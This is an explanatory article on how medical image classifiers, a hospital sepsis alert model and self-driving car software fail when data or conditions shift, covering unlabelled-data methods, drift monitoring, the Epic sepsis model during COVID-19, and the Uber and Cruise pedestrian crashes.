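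On Camelyon17, Sagawa and colleagues tried SwAV, a related method that trains the network to put different views of an image in the same cluster. After they pre-trained the network on unlabelled slides from the new hospital, accuracy there rose from 82.0% to 91.4%, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 7.4 to 2.0 points. Accuracy at the training hospitals was 92.3%, so the gap almost disappeared, which suggests that the new hospital's slides were not inherently much harder to classify.

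The same researchers tested methods of using unlabelled data on eight tasks and found clear gains on only two, tumour slides and satellite images. On wildlife photographs, where the unlabelled images came from additional cameras but not from the test cameras, no method beat ordinary training. A hospital that wants the improvement seen on Camelyon17 should therefore expect to supply its own unlabelled slides before using the model.

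### Training on the model's own guesses

Pseudo-labelling also uses unlabelled images. The engineer trains a model on the labelled images and runs it on the unlabelled ones. If the model's top probability for an image exceeds a threshold, such as 95%, the software treats the prediction as a correct label and trains the model on it.

The confidence threshold removes uncertain predictions but keeps mistakes made with high confidence. If an unfamiliar stain leads the model to classify a tumour as normal tissue with 97% confidence, training on that label reinforces the error. On Camelyon17, pseudo-labelling reduced accuracy at the new hospital from 82.0% to 67.7%, even though the unlabelled images came from that hospital. Accuracy at the training hospitals rose slightly, from 90.6% to 91.3%, so testing only there would not have revealed the drop.

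The variants FixMatch and Noisy Student differ mainly in when they create the labels. FixMatch updates its labels continually from the start of training. It labels a lightly distorted view of each image and trains the model to give the same answer on a heavily distorted one. It reached 71.0%. Noisy Student, which reached 86.7%, finishes training a "teacher" model before using it to label images for a "student". Sagawa and colleagues suggest that frequent label updates do harm, perhaps because the early labels come from a model that has barely learned the task.

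Pseudo-labelling also assumes that every unlabelled image belongs to a known class. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, tested what happens when this is false. They trained classifiers on six kinds of animal from CIFAR-10, with 400 labelled images of each, and added unlabelled images from four classes, varying how many of the four were among the six. When too few of them were, adding the unlabelled images could make the classifier perform worse than training on the labelled images alone.

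Oliver and colleagues did not retune the methods for this experiment, so careful tuning might reduce the harm. But a hospital archive is likely to have the same problem, because it contains diseases missing from the model's list. In a separate test with 4,000 labelled images, pre-training on ImageNet and then fine-tuning gave an error rate of 12.1%, compared with 13.1% for the best method that used unlabelled images. Pre-training gave no convincing results on house numbers, which look much less like ImageNet photographs.

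### Adapting the model during use

Test-time adaptation changes the model after deployment, as new images arrive. One version minimises the entropy of the predictions:

H(x) = −Σ_c p_c(x) log p_c(x)

The software runs the model on a batch of new slides and calculates the average entropy of its predictions. It then adjusts some of the model's parameters to reduce that average and makes the final predictions. A prediction of 60% tumour and 40% normal has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% tumour and 10% normal has an entropy of 0.33, so the adjustment tends to push a 60% prediction towards 90%. This helps if the model is usually right about the new slides but the stain has made it less certain. If the model is usually wrong about them, the adjustment makes it more confident in its mistakes.

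The formula doesn't use the correct label. A model could bring its entropy to zero by classifying every slide as normal with complete certainty, so engineers have to limit how much the parameters can change. The method also makes unknown diseases harder to detect because, unlike outlier exposure, it makes the model more certain about every image it receives.

Oliver and colleagues tested entropy minimisation during training instead of during use. Adding it to another method reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 13.9% to 13.1%. The method should do best when all the unlabelled images belong to known classes, as they did in that test.

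### Five examples of each disease

Few-shot learning is meant for cases where even a small set of labels is hard to obtain. *Towards Few-Shot Learning in the Open World* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard test, in which a model receives K labelled examples of each of N new classes and then classifies other images from those classes. Like the Mahalanobis method, a prototype classifier calculates a centre, or prototype, for each class. It then gives each new image the label of the nearest prototype.

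Suppose a pre-trained network describes each image with two features, and a specialist has labelled five images each of diseases A and B:

| Disease | Features of the five examples | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| B | (7, 2), (8, 1), (8, 2), (8, 3), (9, 2) | (8, 2) |

A new image at (3, 3) is 1.4 units from A's prototype and 5.1 from B's, so the classifier labels it A. With so few examples, each label strongly affects the prototypes. If the image at (2, 2) were replaced by an image of disease B at (8, 2), wrongly labelled A, A's prototype would move to (3.2, 2), a fifth of the way towards B's.

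Suppose a patient has a third disease, and the image has features (4, 9). It is 7.3 units from A and 8.1 from B, so the classifier labels it A, although it is far from all ten examples. Converting the distances to probabilities would not reveal the problem, because a softmax of the negative squared distances, −53 and −65, gives disease A a probability of 99.999%.

*Improving Open-world Continual Learning under the Constraints of Scarce Labeled Data* (Yujie Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a radius r around each class's centre. The method finds the centre nearest to an image and rejects the image as unknown if it lies outside that centre's radius. Choosing r from five examples is difficult. All of class A's examples lie within 1 unit of its centre, but a radius of 1 would reject the ordinary image at (3, 3).

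The method calculates r from the distances to other classes' examples, minus a safety margin. The nearest example of B is 5 units from A's centre, so with a margin of 1 the radius could be 4. This accepts (3, 3) and rejects the third disease. But if B's examples were 12 units further right, the radius would be 16 and the classifier would again label the third disease as A. The training also penalises large radii, which should limit this effect, but the boundary still partly depends on which other diseases are in the training set.

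Once a specialist has identified the third disease in a few rejected images, the software can add a centre for it, as it can with Mahalanobis distance. This avoids catastrophic forgetting only while the network that produces the features stays the same. If engineers retrain that network, the old centres may no longer match its features.

### Choosing which images to label

Active learning reduces the specialist's work by selecting the images that should be most useful to label. The software scores the unlabelled images, a specialist labels the highest-ranked ones, engineers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats. A common rule is to select the images whose predictions are least certain. In the example, an image halfway between the two prototypes would rank first.

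The same rule would put images of the third disease near the bottom of the list, because the classifier gives them a 99.999% probability of being A. Selecting the images farthest from any prototype would find the third disease, but would also pick up blurred or scratched slides. A hospital that expects new diseases could divide the specialist's time between uncertain images and distant ones.

The selected images are a poor basis for measuring accuracy because the software picked them for being difficult or unusual. A hospital therefore needs to label a separate random sample for testing, which offsets some of the labeling that active learning saves.

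### Skin conditions absent from training

In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) tested whether a classifier could detect diseases outside its list of 26 common conditions. Their data were photographs of 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, with at least 100 cases of each listed condition. The other 199 conditions were each rare, but conditions outside the 26 made up about 20% of cases in the service that supplied the data. Guha Roy and colleagues tried to detect the rare conditions rather than classify them because, they write, earlier research had found that few-shot methods did not significantly improve classification of these conditions.

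They used 68 of the rare conditions in training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for testing, with none in more than one group. A simple way to use the first group is to add a class called "other", but this class would have to cover 68 quite different conditions. Guha Roy and colleagues instead gave each rare condition its own class and added a second term to the loss:

loss = −log p(correct condition) − λ log p(correct group)

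Each condition belongs to one of two groups, "common" or "rare", and a group's probability is the sum of its conditions' probabilities. An unknown rare condition may not resemble any one rare condition from training, but the probabilities of all 68 can still add up to a high total, which the detector uses as its score. The table compares the detector with other methods.

| Method | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | Accuracy on common conditions (%) |
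|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 72.1 | 81.3 | 69.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.1 | 90.4 | 69.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9 | 81.0 | 68.2 |
| One "other" class | 75.6 | 72.3 | 72.8 |
| Separate rare classes, λ = 0.1 | 79.4 | 65.9 | 74.0 |
| Ensemble of five such models | 83.0 | 61.4 | 76.3 |

Separate classes improved detection without reducing accuracy for the model in the table, but accuracy fell for three other models with different pre-training. Raising the weight λ to 1 also reduced accuracy on common conditions to 50.5%. Guha Roy and colleagues think Mahalanobis distance did badly because some common conditions had too few examples to estimate the spread of 512 features, so scarce labels can weaken the detector as well as the classifier.

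The ensemble's FPR95 of 61.4% is still high for clinical use. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have rare conditions, it would mean either missing about 123 rare cases or sending about 491 patients with common conditions for unnecessary review, depending on which of the two FPR95 conventions applies.

More variety in the training data helped. AUROC rose from 73.1% with 17 rare conditions in training to 79.4% with 68, and had not clearly levelled off. The test may be harder than real use, where some of the rare conditions would already have been in the training data.

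### Foundation models for pathology

Since these studies, researchers have built foundation models for pathology, which are large networks pre-trained on many slides. Pre-training on slides from enough hospitals might produce features that reflect the tissue and not the stain. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of these models. In all ten, the features strongly represented the hospital a slide came from, and they predicted the hospital more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer.

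Errors suggest that a classifier built on these features used this information, although it could in principle have ignored it. When the classifier chose the wrong type of cancer, it was often because the image resembled images of other cancers from the same hospital. The paper also introduces a robustness index, which compares the influence of biology with that of the hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that only one of the ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, which means that biology had slightly more influence than the hospital.

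*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a larger comparison by Kömen and colleagues, in which 20 models had robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877 and none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692), but the models also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that more data would solve the problem. Correcting both the stain in the images and the hospital's effect on the features did not fully remove the loss of accuracy between hospitals.

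This creates a particular risk for rare diseases. If all five examples of a rare tumour come from one specialist hospital, their prototype will reflect that hospital's stain as well as the tumour. Images of other tumours from the same hospital may then lie closer to the prototype than images of the rare tumour from elsewhere. Examples from several hospitals would reduce the problem, but they may not exist for a very rare disease.

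### Why a few cases cannot validate a model

Oliver and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate how many labelled examples a test needs. If a model's measured error rate comes from n independent examples, it lies within a distance d of the true rate with a probability of at least:

1 − 2 exp(−2nd²)

Measuring accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence requires nearly 20,000 labelled examples, but 185 are enough to measure it to within ten points. A hospital could therefore use about 200 labelled images to discover that pseudo-labelling had cut accuracy from 82% to 68%, but it would need many more to choose between two methods that differ by a point.

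The examples have to be independent, but patches from the same slide are not. Camelyon17's 85,054 test patches come from ten slides at one hospital, so they measure performance on those slides precisely but provide little evidence of how accuracy would vary across a hundred hospitals. Sagawa and colleagues also chose each method's settings using labelled images from a fifth hospital, which a user might not have.

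Rare diseases make the problem worse, because a detector's miss rate can be estimated only from patients who have the disease. Suppose a hospital has five cases and sets the detector's threshold just low enough to catch all of them. The next case is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, so it has a one-in-six chance of scoring lowest and being missed. The measured miss rate is zero, but the expected rate for new cases is about 17%.

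Testing a fixed threshold on new cases avoids this bias but still requires many patients. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of catching all n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate consistent with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the value of m that makes this probability 5%:

| New cases tested, with none missed | Highest miss rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
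| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one patient in 1,000 has the disease, a hospital would have to examine about 299,000 patients to find 299 cases. Researchers can get more cases by pooling rare diseases. Guha Roy and colleagues pooled 937 test cases this way, but these covered 65 conditions, an average of about 14 cases each. Even if a detector caught all 14 cases of one dangerous condition, its true miss rate for that condition could be as high as 19%.

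## A hospital sepsis alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic

A model can pass a hospital's tests and still fail later because the patients change. A well-documented example involves sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it develops, so many hospitals use software that searches patients' records for signs of it.

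Epic Systems, a US maker of health-record software, supplies one of the most widely used of these programs. The program's first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient. It scored patients every 15 minutes, and each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert to staff. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, before COVID-19.

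### The alerts of spring 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's committee for clinical AI decided to switch off the hospital's sepsis model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, attributes the decision to spurious alerts that followed a change in the hospital's patients. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in the fourth week after its first COVID-19 admission. Neither account mentions an automatic monitor.

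Wong, Cao and colleagues counted the alerts at 24 hospitals, using Michigan's threshold of 6 and allowing at most one alert per patient per day. These are daily averages for all the hospitals together:

| Days since first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 to −15 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 to 6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
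| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 to 41 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the week starting on day 21, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. In the second week of the pandemic, the total number of alerts was still slightly below normal because the wards were emptying, so only the share of patients with an alert showed the change.

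Finlayson and colleagues explain the alerts by a change in the causes of fever. A fever that would have suggested a bacterial infection in 2019 often came from a virus in April 2020, so the correct answer for the same record had changed. Statisticians call this concept drift. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average, which can explain the higher share of alerts even if the model was as accurate as before. Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee and co-wrote both papers, gave both reasons in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

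The number of alerts does not show how many were correct, because the researchers did not measure accuracy. Even correct alerts may have been of little use, since hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. Neither paper measured harm to patients, so the only documented problem is extra work for staff during the first wave.

### Accuracy before the pandemic

The model had performed badly before the pandemic too. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 27,697 Michigan patients over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported.

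At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Staff therefore had to check about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. Wong, Otles and colleagues found that only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, so an alert might have made a difference for about four patients a week.

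Epic replied that the hospital had chosen a low threshold and that a higher one would give fewer false alarms (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). This is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more cases and leave the AUROC unchanged.

The labels better explain the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained on these labels learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis. Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could mean only that a doctor already suspected an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*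 (2024) reports that when researchers later restricted the model to data from before any tests or treatment, it did no better than chance.

This history complicates monitoring the model. A drift monitor compares current data with data from a reference period, and the natural reference here would have been 2019, when the model missed two-thirds of cases. If nothing had changed in 2020, the monitor would have raised no alert, even though the model would still have been missing most cases.

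### Familiar patients in an unfamiliar mix

The detectors in earlier sections score one input at a time. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to sepsis with COMPOSER, a model that marks unfamiliar patients as indeterminate instead of giving them a sepsis score. This helps when a patient's record contains errors or gaps, but it may do nothing about a change in the mix of patients.

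Suppose a hospital has routine patients, of whom 5% trigger an alert, and acutely ill patients, of whom 25% do. Then it cancels elective surgery, and more acutely ill patients arrive:

| | Before | During the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Routine patients | 800 | 180 |
| Acutely ill patients | 200 | 480 |
| Alerts for routine patients | 40 | 9 |
| Alerts for acutely ill patients | 50 | 120 |
| Share of all patients with an alert | 9% | 20% |

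Even when alerts rise by 43%, as they did in the 24 hospitals, each acutely ill patient still resembles many in the training data. A detector that examines patients one at a time therefore has no basis for flagging any of them as unusual.

A two-sample test instead compares the groups by calculating how likely a difference at least this large would be if both came from the same distribution. For a rise from 90 alerts among 1,000 patients to 129 among 660, that probability is less than one in a billion.

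Patient records contain many measurements, and a separate test on each would miss changes in how they combine. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records, using a function k that measures how similar two patients are:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are patients from the earlier period, and y and y′ are patients from the later one. If the periods have the same distribution, patients are as similar across periods as within them, and MMD² is zero. In the example, let k be 1 for two patients of the same type and 0 otherwise. Then MMD² is 0.68 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.36, or about 0.56. To test whether chance could explain this value, software can shuffle the patients between the periods many times and recalculate MMD² each time.

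Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, applied MMD to the outputs of a model that predicted death within two weeks. They used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Outputs are easier to compare than the 91 inputs, and they should respond mostly to changes that affect the prediction. The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but a moving 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Short windows can reveal brief changes that would be averaged out over a longer period, but they contain fewer patients, which makes small changes harder to detect.

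The Toronto results also show how hard it is to predict which changes will matter. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. Finlayson and colleagues had listed this change as a hazard, but it produced no detectable shift. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests. That change did produce a detectable shift, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 12 points.

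Hospitals can also track a single figure over time. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes monitors based on the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up each period's excess over a tolerated level. If x is the percentage of patients with an alert in a given week, and the hospital tolerates 10%, the sum is:

S_new = max(0, S_old + x − 10)

In the 24 hospitals, the share was 9% or 10% in each of the eight weeks before the first case, so the sum would have stayed at zero. Over the next four weeks it would have been 0, 1, 6 and 17. With a limit of 5, the alarm would have come in the third week, shortly before Michigan's pause in the fourth. The test is favourable because the limits were set in hindsight and the average over many hospitals fluctuates less than a single hospital's figure.

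### When a clear shift does no harm

With enough data, a statistical test can detect changes too small to matter. Suppose the average age of a hospital's patients rises from 60.0 to 60.3, with a standard deviation of 20 years. With 100,000 patients in each period, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 comparisons, but an increase of about four months would hardly affect a sepsis model. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026), on monitors for chest X-rays, warns that treating every statistically significant shift as harmful causes unnecessary alarms.

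Large shifts can be harmless to accuracy too. In the example with two types of patient, suppose 5% of alerts for routine patients and 20% of those for acutely ill patients are correct. Then 12 of the 90 alerts (13%) are correct before the pandemic, and about 24 of 129 (19%) are correct during it. Alerts have become more reliable on average despite the obvious shift, but nurses have 43% more of them to answer.

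If fever has also become a less reliable sign of sepsis, so that only 5% of alerts for acutely ill patients are correct, then about six of the 129 alerts are real. The records and scores are the same as in the previous case, so a two-sample test on either gives the same result. The two cases correspond to the explanations given by Wong, Cao and colleagues and by Finlayson and colleagues. The hospital would have needed labels to find out which explanation was right.

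Slow drift can have a modest effect by comparison. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* compares how a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 performed in that period and in 2017–2019. Among 100 later patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than at its earlier level of performance.

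### Waiting for labels

Once a hospital knows which patients developed sepsis, it can compare the alerts with the outcomes. The Michigan study recorded about eight sepsis cases a day. Under Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the share of cases caught to within ten percentage points requires 185 cases, or 23 days at that rate. Measuring it to within five requires 738 cases, or about three months. The inequality is conservative, and the usual approximation requires roughly half as many cases, but collecting even that many is slow in a pandemic that transformed the wards in three weeks.

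Each label also takes time. In the Toronto study, nobody could know whether a prediction of death within two weeks was wrong until the two weeks had passed. Subasri and colleagues report that, in a simulation on past data, retraining the model when the monitor detected drift improved its performance during the pandemic. But retraining also has to wait for outcomes. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of more than 109,000 cases at a German university hospital, notes that nobody could foresee how far the data would change, so this kind of adjustment was possible only in retrospect.

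Alerts can distort the labels. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, describe how treatment prompted by an alert can prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose 200 of 1,000 alerted patients would have developed sepsis, and prompt treatment prevents it in 80 of them. The records then contain 120 correct alerts instead of 200, so the model appears less accurate because staff acted on its alerts.

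The opposite error is possible when the definition of sepsis includes treatment. Under Sepsis-3, a standard definition, researchers infer a suspected infection from cultures and repeated doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order these, the alert can help create the label that makes it look correct.

### The second version

Michigan evidently turned the model back on after the pause. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that Michigan and three other health systems used the original version for live alerts until they installed its successor, which Epic released in 2022. The second version combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients.

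Across 227,091 encounters, the new version had an AUROC of 82% to 92%, depending on the health system, compared with 65% to 84% for the old one. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so using one system's threshold at the other would have produced quite different performance. The study also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model has no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

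Measured accuracy depends on the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 test of the model's second version at Mass General Brigham, where staff did not see its scores. Under Sepsis-3, 5,832 of 198,494 encounters involved sepsis, and the AUROC was 89%. Under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, there were 2,366 cases and the AUROC was 94%. Under a third definition, designed for public-health surveillance, the AUROC was 85%. A hospital that changed definitions could therefore mistake the resulting change in measured accuracy for drift. With the definitions held fixed, weekly checks found no drift during the five-and-a-half-month study.

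According to Wong, Currey and colleagues, Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second for live predictions.

### Monitoring after deployment

Formal monitoring plans seem to be rare. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. In the Stanford policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (May 2026), Fang, Cheuy and colleagues urge policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide such monitoring, which suggests that the US did not yet generally require it.

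Proposals differ on how often to check the model. *TRIAGE* (2026) recommends monitoring its inputs, confidence and predicted risks while labels are missing, then testing it periodically on new patients. It also recommends examining subgroups separately, since performance can decline in one while the average stays stable. Citing ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, it recommends that hospitals name who is responsible for monitoring and decide in advance what will trigger a correction.

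The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposed in September 2025 that hospitals revalidate devices less and less often as long as their outputs remain stable. This saves work, but it relies on past stability predicting future stability. A model whose outputs had been stable since 2018 would have been due for few checks in spring 2020. The institute also proposed monitoring against clinical outcomes, but only for devices whose own programming makes their outputs unpredictable, which would probably exclude a fixed formula like Epic's first version.

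Hospitals don't need a statistical test to detect changes they plan. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate when the unit changed its record-keeping software, which stored the same measurements differently. Finlayson and colleagues therefore want hospital committees to review models whenever equipment, software or treatment changes, and to make it easy for clinicians to report odd behaviour, as Michigan's nurses did.

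Wong, Cao and colleagues add that hospitals must be able to disable alerts quickly. Michigan fell back on ordinary clinical judgement, and from the 2019 figures the hospital seems to have lost little by doing so. Disabling alerts may be harder when the model is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not run both versions silently for a fair comparison, because the hospitals had come to depend on them for patient care.

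## The Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023

A self-driving car may have only seconds to respond to an event that its software does not handle. Investigators have reconstructed two such failures to within fractions of a second. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road.

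### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own driving software and with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The table is based on the car's log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

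| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
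| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was moving towards the car's lane.

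Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's speed if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. The NTSB's earlier *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

A person walking a bicycle across traffic where there was no crossing violated the software's assumptions. Its list of classes included both pedestrians and bicycles, and the log recorded no sensor fault.

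### The suppressed braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. A situation counted as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³.

The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no warning during that second. When it ended, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the crash, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

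When the suppression began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if it had started braking at once within its limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because braking that could increase by only 5 m/s³ would take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². After the crash, Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

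The car had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact to stop completely within the original limits. By then, it had been detecting Herzberg for more than three seconds. The failure to predict her path therefore seems to have mattered more than the suppression did.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the suppression. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it had already studied. The new version also contained other changes, so the result does not show how much keeping the earlier positions helped. Uber also reported no increase in false emergency braking, but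 it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it, so she was looking away for almost all the time the car was detecting Herzberg. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

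The Board traced her inattention partly to Uber. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it closely, an effect called automation complacency, and Uber did not adequately guard against it. The company recorded video of its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and that the unit testing the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

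Uber's software also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Without Volvo's system or a second operator, one distracted person was the only safeguard. The contributing factors listed by the Board also included Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

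### A second collision in San Francisco

Cruise's taxi had no operator or passengers. On the night of 2 October 2023, it was crossing a junction beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman crossing against the signal walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where the Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi. Cruise (2024) published a legal review by Quinn Emanuel and an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent, which is the source of the times below.

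| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan indicate a possible collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane; the taxi is about 6.5 metres from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.3 | The software labels her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
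| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off again |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The software tracked the woman accurately while she was walking. It checked whether her path or the Nissan's would conflict with the taxi's, but not whether she and the Nissan might collide. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. The taxi braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead, but it did not identify what was there.

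Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided hitting her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed. Yet it wrote in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, more than two seconds earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, and redactions in the published analysis hide much of the reasoning. Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

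### Why the fallback dragged her

The taxi's response depended on where its software located the impact. The software estimated this from its record of nearby objects just before the collision. The lidar sensors could detect little of the woman except a raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed her beside the taxi and classified the collision as a side impact.

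A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software used a less severe response, pulling over in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the taxi's position as a place to stop. The taxi moved off one-twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

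The taxi stopped only because its wheels were turning at different rates, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. It still had not detected that someone was underneath. If the wheel speeds had not differed, the taxi might have gone on for as much as 100 feet. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the side cameras throughout.

This happened because the collision software had the object's location wrong. A better label would not have prevented it, since the software already treated every object that was not a vehicle, including unidentified ones, as a possible pedestrian.

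Cruise designed the pullover to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, this condition does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. Leaving a traffic lane is sensible after a minor knock, but dangerous with a person under the car. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have waited for permission from Cruise's remote staff, who connected when it was already pulling over.

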